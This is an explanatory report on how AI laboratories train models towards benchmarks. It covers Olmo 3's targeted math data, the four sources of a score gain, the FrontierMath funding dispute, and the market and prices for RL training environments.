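# How AI laboratories train towards benchmarks, and why the resulting gains are uneven

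## What does it mean to hill-climb a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 bug reports from open-source software projects. A model edits the code, and automatic tests determine whether the edit counts as a fix. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, announce each new model with a table of benchmark scores. They also use scores internally to choose between versions of a model. Developers hill-climb a benchmark when they do this repeatedly, changing a model or its training and keeping the changes that raise the score. The term comes from mathematical optimisation, where a hill-climbing algorithm keeps making small changes that improve the result and stops when no small change does.

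Models have improved far more on some skills than on others, and one explanation is that they improve most on the skills developers target. Testing that explanation requires knowing what the models were trained on, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about this. The fullest public record comes from open models, especially Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025 with its data, code and intermediate versions. For the closed laboratories, the evidence is largely what current and former staff, and the laboratories' suppliers, choose to say.

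### The stages of training

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage, from web pages, academic papers and code repositories. Although the aim is breadth, developers still choose what to emphasise. The Olmo team adjusted the proportions of its sources, repeated the higher-quality documents, and built a suite of benchmarks to guide such decisions.

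Midtraining continues the same exercise on much less data, and developers begin to pick that data for a particular purpose. Olmo 3's team chose 100 billion midtraining tokens, under 2% of the pre-training total, to strengthen mathematics, code, question answering, instruction following and reasoning. *ReMiT* (2026) describes how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, falls from a plateau to nearly zero during this phase. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no standard definition, and *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats hearsay that it came from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024.

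The next stage is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers or successful attempts at a task. Many developers, including the Olmo team, then train it on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checked rewards, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. A simple grader might just compare the model's answer to a sum with the known answer. In both SFT and RL, developers choose training material to improve a particular skill.

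In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) calls RL of this kind the major new training stage of 2025 and says it absorbed computing power that laboratories had meant for pre-training, but he gives no figures. The shift is smaller in the open record. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pre-training, midtraining and a short extension to longer texts took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The team later continued RL for another 21 days on fewer processors.

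RL matters for benchmarks however much of the compute it uses, because both RL and benchmarks use tasks with graders. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that the same RL environment (the setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository) can be used to train a model, to benchmark it, or to provide examples for SFT.

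### Once round the loop

Microsoft AI (2026) subtitled its technical report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 *Building a Hill-Climbing Machine*. The machine comprises data pipelines, RL environments, evaluation suites and safety tests. The company plots the model's score on SWE-bench Verified over what it calls a "code-heavy agentic climb". The Olmo 3 record shows a single cycle of this process in more detail.

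The loop starts with a benchmark score to track. The Olmo team tracked scores on benchmarks including MATH, which consists of competition problems. The next step is to get training data that resembles the benchmark. MATH comes with 7,500 training problems, separate from its test problems, and for each of these the team generated 100 similar problems, with solutions in Python code and discussions of the solutions in conversational English. The resulting dataset, TinyMATH, contained 1.14 billion tokens.

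To find out whether such data helps, developers run ablations, which compare training runs that differ in one ingredient. The Olmo team briefly trained a partly trained model on equal amounts of TinyMATH and web text. Its score rose by 13.2 points on MATH and by 13.9 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. Both gains are measured from the model's own earlier score, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than from TinyMATH. After about 80 such trials on 25 mathematical sources, the team kept five. It then tested them together with the sources selected from other domains in full-length trial runs of midtraining before settling on the final mixture.

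Then the developer trains at scale and measures again. The smaller Olmo 3 base model scored 40.0% on MATH, which was tracked during development, against 19.1% for its predecessor, OLMo 2. On Deepmind Math, a held-out benchmark that guided no training decisions, it scored 23.7% against 16.2%. Much else had changed between the two models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the mathematical data. But it does show why developers hold benchmarks out, because the 21-point rise on MATH would have been a poor forecast of the 7.5-point rise on Deepmind Math.

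Training data can match a benchmark even more closely. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes RL on software tasks from an adapted version of the pipeline used to build FeatureBench, followed by an evaluation on FeatureBench. This differs from training on the test, provided the test tasks are kept out of the training data. Still, aiming at a skill is hard to separate from aiming at a score in practice. Ettinger and colleagues write that their data target a core capability such as code instead of a specific benchmark, yet they describe TinyMATH as data to improve performance on MATH.

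In his essay *The Second Half* (April 2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, described AI research as a loop in which researchers invent methods that hill-climb benchmarks, the field builds harder benchmarks, and the cycle repeats. In Yao's account, a single recipe has made progress on benchmarks routine. It combines large-scale language pre-training with subsequent RL on models that reason in text before they act. He writes that a new method for one task might improve results by 5%, while OpenAI's next o-series reasoning model improves them by 30% "without explicitly targeting it".

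If Yao is right, scores can rise a long way without targeted training. Eight months later, Karpathy gives nearly the opposite account, in which teams in the laboratories "inevitably construct environments adjacent to" the areas that benchmarks occupy. Yao's percentages are illustrations and Karpathy offers no examples, so neither statement settles how much of the climbing is deliberate. Outsiders can hardly check, because no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it climbed, as Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo 3 team, observes in his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

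### Four sources of a higher score

Suppose a model scores 20% on a benchmark of 500 bug reports from a dozen Python projects, then 70% after a round of targeted training. It now solves 250 more tasks, which could have happened in at least four ways.

The model may have memorised answers. The projects and their fixes are publicly available online, so if the fixes entered the training data, the model can reproduce them. This contamination can be accidental. Lambert lists several popular open training sets in which he and his colleagues found benchmark material.

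Familiarity with the test's format can have the same effect. A model that finds the right correction but submits it in a form the grader rejects scores zero, and a little practice with the expected form fixes many of these failures. Lambert cites a survey in which a format mismatch cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. He also points to two math datasets that mark the final answer differently, where training on both can give worse results than training on either one alone.

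A third possibility is that the model has learned a real but narrow skill. It can repair these dozen projects, with their particular conventions and recurring faults, but the skill does not extend to other software. Yao recalls that a language model he trained in 2019 to play text-based games needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and that this did not help it in new ones. A fourth possibility is that the model has learned a broad skill and would now repair unfamiliar software about as well as it repairs these projects.

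The score is an average of passes and fails, and all four causes turn fails into passes. One can write the gain as

50 = *m* + *f* + *n* + *b*

where the letters stand for the points due to memorised answers, format, narrow skill and broad skill. One equation cannot fix four unknowns; *m* = 50 fits it as well as *b* = 50. (Even the sum is a simplification, since the causes interact: a model may need the format before any skill becomes visible.)

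In the same example, the model's score on a similar benchmark, with bug reports from other projects and a different answer format, rises from 20% to 25%. If broad skill carries over fully and nothing else does, *b* is about 5, and the remaining 45 points are split among *m*, *f* and *n* in unknown proportions. This makes it unlikely that broad skill explains the whole gain. The estimate of 5 is also uncertain. If the similar benchmark has only 100 tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about six points, treating the two runs as independent samples. A faulty grader or an unfamiliar harness (the software around a model during a test) could also hide a broad skill that the model does have.

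Other tests can separate the causes further, because each leads one to expect a different pattern.

| Source of the gain | Same tasks, details changed | Same tasks, new answer format | New tasks, same projects | Close relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Mostly lost | Mostly kept | Lost | No gain |
| Familiar format | Kept | Lost | Kept | Gain only if the format matches |
| Narrow skill | Kept | Kept | Kept | Little gain |
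| Broad skill | Kept | Kept | Kept | Similar gain |

Real results are seldom as stark as the invented one, and they are harder to interpret. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) reports that after RL on 100 synthetic environments, a model gained 9.2 and 6.4 points on two sets of tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and 3.7 points on SWE-bench Verified. The model had less room to improve on SWE-bench Verified, where it started at 73.4%, than on the first Terminal-Bench-style set, where it started at 40.0%. As a share of the tasks it had been failing, its gains were 14% on SWE-bench Verified, 15% on the first set and 8% on the second, so transfer looks weaker in points than it does in these shares. Gains in points are easiest to compare when both scores start at the same level, which is why the invented model starts at 20% on both.

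Benchmaxxing is slang for hill-climbing that yields little of value. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, defines it as training towards benchmark success in ways that diverge from what users care about. Hill-climbing is the wider and more neutral term, since training towards a benchmark can also produce a broad skill.

### "Jagged" and "spiky"

People in the field call a model jagged or spiky when it is very strong at one skill and weak at a neighbouring one. "Jagged" goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on many tasks but worsened it on another that seemed similarly difficult. They used "frontier" to mean the line between what the tool could and could not do well. The metaphor described the use of AI at work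 and did not explain how the unevenness arose in training.

Karpathy argued in his 2025 review that models "spike" in ability near domains where a program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning can run there for a long time. The resulting abilities are jagged, as human intelligence is, though in a different shape. Benchmarks are checkable in this way almost by definition. If he is right, the skills whose progress is easiest to measure are also the easiest to train, so benchmark scores will tend to overstate a model's overall ability.

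In a later post, which the developer Simon Willison quotes, he compares OpenAI's voice mode, which answers simple questions badly, with the company's coding agent, which can work for an hour on restructuring an entire code base. The comparison is poor evidence about any single model because, as Willison points out, the voice mode runs on a much older one.

Unevenness also appears within a single field. The evaluation organisation METR uses software tasks to measure how long a job an AI system can complete. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an essay on those tasks, suggests, as a best guess, that closeness to the training data explains part of the unevenness. Karpathy instead emphasises checkable answers. The two explanations make different predictions about a skill that a program could easily check but for which no laboratory has gathered tasks. That skill should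 improve along with mathematics and code if checkability is enough, but lag until a laboratory trains for it if closeness to the training data is what matters.

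## How do laboratories decide which benchmarks to climb?

The main clues to how laboratories choose benchmarks are the ones companies advertise, accounts from people in the industry, and some contract terms that came out in a dispute over one mathematics benchmark. Four features plausibly make a benchmark a target: the public will see the score when the model is released, models still have room to improve, a program can easily grade the answers, and the skill being tested is worth money. The evidence that commercial value affects the choice is the weakest of the four.

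### What companies advertise

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases from 2025. The releases came from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different ones. The study excludes technical reports and model cards because it focuses on what companies tell the general public.

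The developers' choices overlap very little. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were cited by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, came next in a ranking that combines the number of developers with the number of releases. The tenth benchmark in the ranking appeared in only 24.5% of releases, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

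The selection also turns over fast. About 72% of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025 were at most three years old, and 28% dated from 2025. The dataset covers only one year, so these figures show the benchmarks' age and don't measure turnover directly. At least one date is also wrong, since Baack and colleagues name SWE-bench Verified as the most widely adopted benchmark from 2025, but OpenAI published it in August 2024. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions that did come out in 2025, was the ninth most popular benchmark that year.

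Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product in the market. They give the example of LiveCodeBench, whose creators describe it as a test of coding. Only 53.7% of the releases that cited it presented it that way, while others categorised it under reasoning or agents. Doubts about a benchmark's quality did not seem to deter companies either. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published literature contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, yet more than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the estimate.

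None of this directly shows what the companies trained for. A developer could run a finished model on a hundred benchmarks and advertise only the ten on which it happened to do well, which could also explain why many benchmarks appear only once. The few that recur across developers and releases are more likely to be training targets, because a company knows in advance that readers will look for them.

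### What makes a target attractive

Press coverage gives companies a reason to care about public scores. When Elon Musk called xAI's Grok 4 "the smartest AI in the world", Futurism, in *Leaderboard of Legends*, checked the claim against LMArena, a public leaderboard where users rate models' responses. Grok 4 ranked third overall. A higher rank would have made the claim easier to defend, so xAI had an incentive to improve it, but this doesn't show that xAI trained for the leaderboard.

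Room for improvement matters because a benchmark on which every new model scores above 90% no longer separates a model from its rivals. Baack and colleagues' rankings fit this explanation. Among closed models, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 2020, ranked 35th. MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more wrong options per question, ranked 16th, and the much harder Humanity's Last Exam ranked sixth. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, MMLU still ranked sixth. Closed models have generally been stronger, so their makers had less to gain from an old test. But the harder benchmarks are also newer, and a preference for new benchmarks could produce the same order.

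Grading should take little computation because hill-climbing needs a score after every change. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level mathematics, a model submits its answer as a short Python function, and a program checks whether the result is right. This check takes very little computation, even though the attempt may take a lot. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) allows the model up to a million tokens for each problem but gives the submitted function only 30 seconds to run on ordinary hardware.

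The most popular benchmarks of 2025 follow the same pattern. Ten of the top 15 test mathematics at least in part and three test coding, and software can score all 15 without a person reading each response. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because benchmarks that need expert markers are rarer to begin with. LMArena is a counterexample, since it relies on people's votes and companies still care about their rank on it.

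The need for automatic grading can limit what a benchmark covers before any laboratory chooses to climb it. Epoch AI's later benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, includes only problems whose solutions a program can verify. The first 14 lean towards combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch found the most problems of this kind. Epoch warns that such problems tend to be concrete and may not call for "theory building", so progress on them may not carry over to the rest of mathematics. A laboratory that climbs the benchmark would therefore favour these kinds of problems, even if it did not intend to specialise.

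It is harder to document that laboratories choose benchmarks for their commercial value. In the 2025 announcements, agentic skills, such as planning and using software tools, became more prominent, while mathematics, coding and academic reasoning became less so. All 12 of the strategic-planning benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data date from that year. Companies sell agents to do office and programming work, so they have a business reason to show progress there. Some also write their own tests of such work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. But agentic benchmarks also had the most room for improvement, and the announcements are not enough to separate that motive from the commercial one.

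The competition over coding shows a commercial motive more plainly. In *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*, Kay describes how xAI went through a series of leaders and staff and then brought in outside help to catch up with Anthropic in coding. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, xAI trained its coding models on Claude's outputs for months. After Anthropic cut off official access in January 2026, xAI engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service.

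Both accounts rely on reporting by The Information, so they do not confirm each other. If they are right, xAI chose a skill in which a competitor led and then looked for the quickest way to acquire it. Training on a competitor's outputs can raise coding scores, so results on a coding benchmark can rise sharply even if no one was aiming at that benchmark.

### From an evaluation to a training environment

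In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, described how a benchmark can shape training without anyone explicitly deciding to climb it. He and Patel were discussing, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, why models do so well on evaluations yet make elementary mistakes in use. He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

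Sutskever says that in pre-training, nobody had to think hard about which data to use, because the answer was "everything". In RL, a team has to choose from an enormous variety of environments it could build. He says people take inspiration from evaluations, because they want the model to do well at its release, and ask what RL training could help with a given test. If models also generalise poorly from what they practise, he argues, the result would be strong scores alongside disappointing performance in real use.

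Sutskever hedges this account in two ways. He reports only as hearsay ("from what I hear") that all the companies have teams producing new RL environments. He also thinks that the borrowing from evaluations "is done inadvertently", which seems to conflict with his own example, in which someone asks outright which training would improve a score. Both could be true if the team means to improve the score but does not notice how far this narrows the training as a whole, though Sutskever does not say this.

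Karpathy thinks teams inevitably build environments close to the benchmarks, and adds that laboratories can get a weaker form of the same effect by generating synthetic data. Neither man names a team, a benchmark or a model. Their agreement shows that experienced researchers find the mechanism plausible, but it does not amount to two independent observations of it.

A laboratory can end up training towards a benchmark even if everyone involved acts reasonably. Suppose a manager asks for better performance on software engineering, and the team needs a way to measure its progress. The laboratory already reports SWE-bench Verified scores when it releases models, so the team uses that benchmark. When the model fails on a certain kind of bug, the team builds more training tasks with bugs of that kind. Software tasks that the benchmark leaves out produce no failures for the team to examine, so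 the team builds no new training data for them, even though nobody has copied a test question or decided to neglect those tasks.

### When the laboratory pays for the benchmark

A laboratory that writes or funds a benchmark influences what the test measures and may see the problems before its competitors do. This practice is growing. Baack and colleagues count 36 benchmarks that a developer fully or partly created and then used to advertise its own models. More than half date from 2025, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

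The best documented case is FrontierMath. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of original problems that would take specialists hours or days. To keep the problems secret, contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided discussing them by email. Many contributors did not know that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. The public first learned of OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day the company announced its model o3 and claimed a score of about 25% on FrontierMath.

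In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, argued that mathematicians should have known who might use their work before they agreed to contribute. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use them in training.

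Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, which formed the core of the benchmark. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it could not share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch was also finalising a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. The contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission, but not from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

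Much of the argument on LessWrong was about whether OpenAI could be trusted not to train on the problems. Some commenters pointed out that a laboratory can gain a good deal without doing so. An outside body that holds the test scores a finished model once and reports the result, whereas a laboratory with its own copy can score dozens of small trial models and intermediate versions, and keep whichever training changes raise the score. A promise not to train on the benchmark would not prevent this kind of hill-climbing, because the problems never enter the training data. Written solutions could help further, for instance in developing graders that judge each step of an argument.

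Exclusive access also makes comparisons between companies less fair. OpenAI could use the problems to guide its research, while Google and Anthropic could at most learn their models' final scores.

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath can reasonably be defended. Good problems are expensive, and Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. One commenter estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Besiroglu argued that laboratories benefit from tests their models have not seen, and a company that compromises its own benchmark loses a useful measure of progress. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, also denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders cannot verify the denial, but OpenAI had held the problems for only a few months when it announced o3, which left little time to use them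 in development.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but he wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Epoch measured about 10% when OpenAI released o3 to the public. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates that result to 18 April.

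The gap is poor evidence that o3 had learned the answers. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed, so Epoch tested a different system from the one behind the December claim. OpenAI also had access to most of the benchmark, and a model that had memorised those problems should have done well on them whoever ran the test, unless the later tuning had erased what it had learned. The episode does show that a company can announce a record on a benchmark it paid for, and that months can pass before anyone else checks the claim on a model the public can use.

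The arrangement continued after the dispute. OpenAI commissioned harder problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI still listed the company as having exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. That month Epoch released a major update to address errors in 42% of the problems. A laboratory that had used the earlier version to choose between models would sometimes have preferred the one whose output matched an incorrect reference answer.

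Epoch AI took a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, for its benchmark of unsolved problems, and changed the terms of access. It publishes the problems and sells access to the programs that check the solutions, and it has committed to offering that access uniformly and giving no one exclusive rights. Laboratories can still pay to use the checkers as often as their research requires, but their competitors can buy the same access.

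## What training tasks do laboratories buy, and at what price?

A laboratory that wants to improve a skill through RL needs thousands of tasks that exercise it, each with a grader. The web has no stock of such tasks comparable to the text it supplied for pre-training, so laboratories build their own or pay other companies to build them. Much of the public information about this trade comes from sellers, who benefit if buyers believe good tasks are scarce and worth a high price.

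### Inside a coding task

Suppose a programmer fixed a bug in an open-source Python library. A supplier can turn that fix into a training task by starting from the commit (a saved version of the code) just before it. The environment is a copy of the repository at that commit, packaged with an operating system and tools for reading, editing and running files. The instruction describes the bug and asks the model to fix it. The grader is a set of tests, some of which fail on the buggy code and must pass after the model's edit. The rest already pass and must keep passing, so that the model isn't rewarded for a fix that breaks other code.

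A task in SWE-bench Verified has the same parts. A supplier can therefore reproduce the benchmark's form completely while using none of its repositories.

Software can do much of the work of making tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public benchmark of Python tasks. The pipeline starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and keeps those that developers accepted, that have an adequate description and that add or alter tests. A language model reads each project's installation files and writes instructions for running it. A program then runs the tests with and without the original fix, and keeps the task only if the fix makes every failing test pass and breaks none of the others. About 21,000 tasks remain, under 5% of the proposed changes.

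Another pipeline, SWE-smith, gets more tasks out of each repository by inserting bugs into working code and keeping each bug that makes at least one existing test fail. Kourabi and Patel expect that the leading laboratories combine the two methods. That is an inference, but DeepSeek did train its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Training sets and benchmarks built this way will resemble each other even if nobody is trying to raise a benchmark score, because both start from the same public code and keep only the changes that tests can check.

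### Copied websites and simulated offices

Suppliers build copies of websites for models to train on. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of Airbnb, with realistic listings, prices and filters. The model receives a structured description of each page and responds with clicks and typed text. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for certain dates, and the grader checks the final answer. On a live site, the right answer could change from day to day, and some sites, including Amazon, block most AI agents.

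A copied spreadsheet program works in a similar way. The model gets raw sales data and must summarize revenue by region, and the grader compares the summary with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment more often contains a single task, because setting up another repository costs little.

Office work often has no single correct output that a program can check. In Sequoia Capital's talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* (around mid-2026), Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data supplier Mercor, describes how his company handles this in law. Lawyers outline a case based on a project from their own practice, including its emails and files. With help from AI models, they turn the outline into a full set of documents, which Mercor loads into copies of Google's office software. The lawyers also write the questions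 and a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each answer.

Foody argues that experts have to write the criteria because a model cannot reliably recognise its own mistakes. He sells experts' time, so he has an interest in this view, but legal tasks clearly take more labour to produce than simple coding tasks. A program can extract thousands of simple coding tasks from fixes programmers have already made, while someone has to write each legal task and its rubric. A laboratory that spent the same amount on both would get far more coding tasks, and that alone could make its model's progress uneven.

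Some products follow a benchmark even more closely. Prime Intellect, which runs an open collection of environments, has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks. Mercor publishes a leaderboard for APEX Agents, the dataset that includes its legal tasks, and has also used the dataset for training. Foody reports that the open model GLM 4.7 rose from 4.7% to 26.6% in corporate law after training on 1,800 of these tasks. He does not say whether the model was tested on different tasks from those it trained on, so the gain could partly come from memorised answers.

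Laboratories use these tasks mainly for RL. They can also use them as benchmarks or as a source of examples for SFT, which needs only one successful attempt at each task. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. A founder said that laboratories behind the frontier lean towards SFT, because large-scale RL is hard to run. Suppliers often don't know which use a customer intends.

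### Who builds them

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Almost all were new, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They compete with older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. According to one founder, the older firms' main advantage is that they can staff a large project quickly.

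Since then the largest suppliers have grown. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments, in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*). Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a financial document reported by The Information and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models, and Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to the experts it hires.

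Laboratories also build environments themselves. This avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps training priorities secret, and in fields such as AI research their own staff are the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently moved substantially more of the work in-house. Known purchases therefore show only part of what a laboratory is training for, and may leave out the projects it most wants to hide.

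Kourabi and Patel describe how the big laboratories differ in their buying, but do not say how they know most of this. They believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment suppliers and is often a new company's first customer. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team of human experts. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do the buying. Google also has less need to pay for copies of office software because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail.

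Chinese laboratories buy from American suppliers too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. The estimate covers all kinds of data and does not list environments separately. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to such environments did much to improve the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they offer no experiment that separates its effect from that of other changes.

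### Which skills attract the money

The first training tasks were in mathematics and coding. Mathematical tasks are cheap to make because a problem with a checkable answer needs no simulated software. But one interviewee told Barber and Denain that demand for them might be shrinking, and a founder said that training on them transfers less well to other skills. Demand for coding tasks remains strong, and buyers increasingly want tasks that reproduce a programmer's whole working setup, including the software for tracking bugs and assigning work.

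The interviewees expected the fastest growth in routine office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. One founder said that laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office work is both. This remark is more direct evidence of a commercial motive than the benchmarks companies advertise, although it comes from someone who hopes to sell the tasks.

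When a listener asked how Mercor sets its prices, Foody said that customers want to be "at the frontier on a given leaderboard". Mercor estimates what that position is worth to the customer and how many tasks it would take to get there, then calculates a price per task. He didn't name a leaderboard, and his only example of a buyer was Nvidia, which he thought would probably pay $1 billion to have a leading open model. In China, 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports of companies buying questions to climb leaderboards.

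### What they cost

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees say a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but rarely do. Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, reports that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, which would come to several million dollars. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, though this figure comes from a single interviewee.

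A laboratory pays more for exclusive rights, which keep its competitors from buying the same material. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The difference may be this large because an exclusive deal prevents the seller from selling to other laboratories, and only a handful of laboratories have very large budgets.

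Foody later gave a wider range, from $50 to $10,000 a task. In his example, an expert who works ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a margin. He also mentioned a price of $2,000 for legal tasks and said that some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month.

Those last two numbers are hard to reconcile. At $2,000 each, 50,000 tasks would cost $100 million a month, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue from all its customers in the first half of 2026. Either large orders cost much less per task, or such orders are recent and exceptional.

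Chinese developers also buy recordings of people using software. 硅星人 reports prices as high as 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task.

The best-known figure for total spending comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. No public figure shows what Anthropic went on to spend. At $200 to $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Even that sum would be small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026.

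### A budget for 1,000 tasks

At the usual prices, 1,000 training tasks cost between $200,000 and $2 million. If those prices are for non-exclusive sales, exclusive rights would raise the total to between $800,000 and $10 million.

Training on the tasks may cost more than buying them. Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering environments, estimates that a laboratory uses about $2,400 of compute on each task, or $2.4 million for 1,000. A comment under Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) lists the inputs. Each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50. The model makes 64 attempts at each task, and the laboratory uses the task in five training runs:

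$7.50 × 64 × 5 = $2,400

Mechanize argues from this that cheap tasks are a false economy. A buyer who saves $1,000 by choosing a worse task may then waste $2,400 of compute on it. The company profits if buyers accept this argument.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with the direction of Mechanize's argument but thinks it overstates what laboratories will soon spend on an average environment "by maybe 10x or more". He argues that many tasks are small and need far fewer tokens than Mechanize assumes. Mechanize also uses the price outside customers pay, $15 per million tokens, which can easily be three times a laboratory's own cost. And laboratories can buy more computing power faster than suppliers can produce more good tasks, so he expects spending on environments to be nearer a tenth of spending on RL compute. He accepts that the gap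 is narrower for the hardest software tasks.

The prices reported a few months later do not settle the disagreement. They range from $200, about a tenth of Mechanize's compute figure, to $2,000, which nearly matches it. Nobody has published how many tasks sell at each price.

Mercor's training run allows a rough check on Mechanize's estimate of compute costs. Foody put the run's cost at about $500,000 for 1,800 tasks, or $280 a task. Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 a task covers five runs, so a single run would cost $480 a task. The two figures concern different models and different kinds of work.

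If each task cost $2,000, Mercor's 1,800 tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute. A small company adapting an existing open model may therefore have more reason to economise on tasks than a laboratory running RL at the largest scale.

A demanding benchmark can cost much more. Heiner, who works for Surge, gives a hypothetical budget of $15 million for 1,000 coding tasks. He assumes that each takes a software engineer 60 hours, at a salary of $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour. Replacing a third of the tasks each year, as models learn to solve them, would cost another $5 million each time.

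| Expense for 1,000 tasks | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Buying training tasks | Barber and Denain's interviews | $0.2 million to $2 million |
| Compute for five training runs | Mechanize's estimate | $2.4 million |
| Compute for one training run | Mercor's run, scaled down from 1,800 tasks | $0.28 million |
| Writing an expert coding benchmark | Heiner's hypothetical budget | $15 million |

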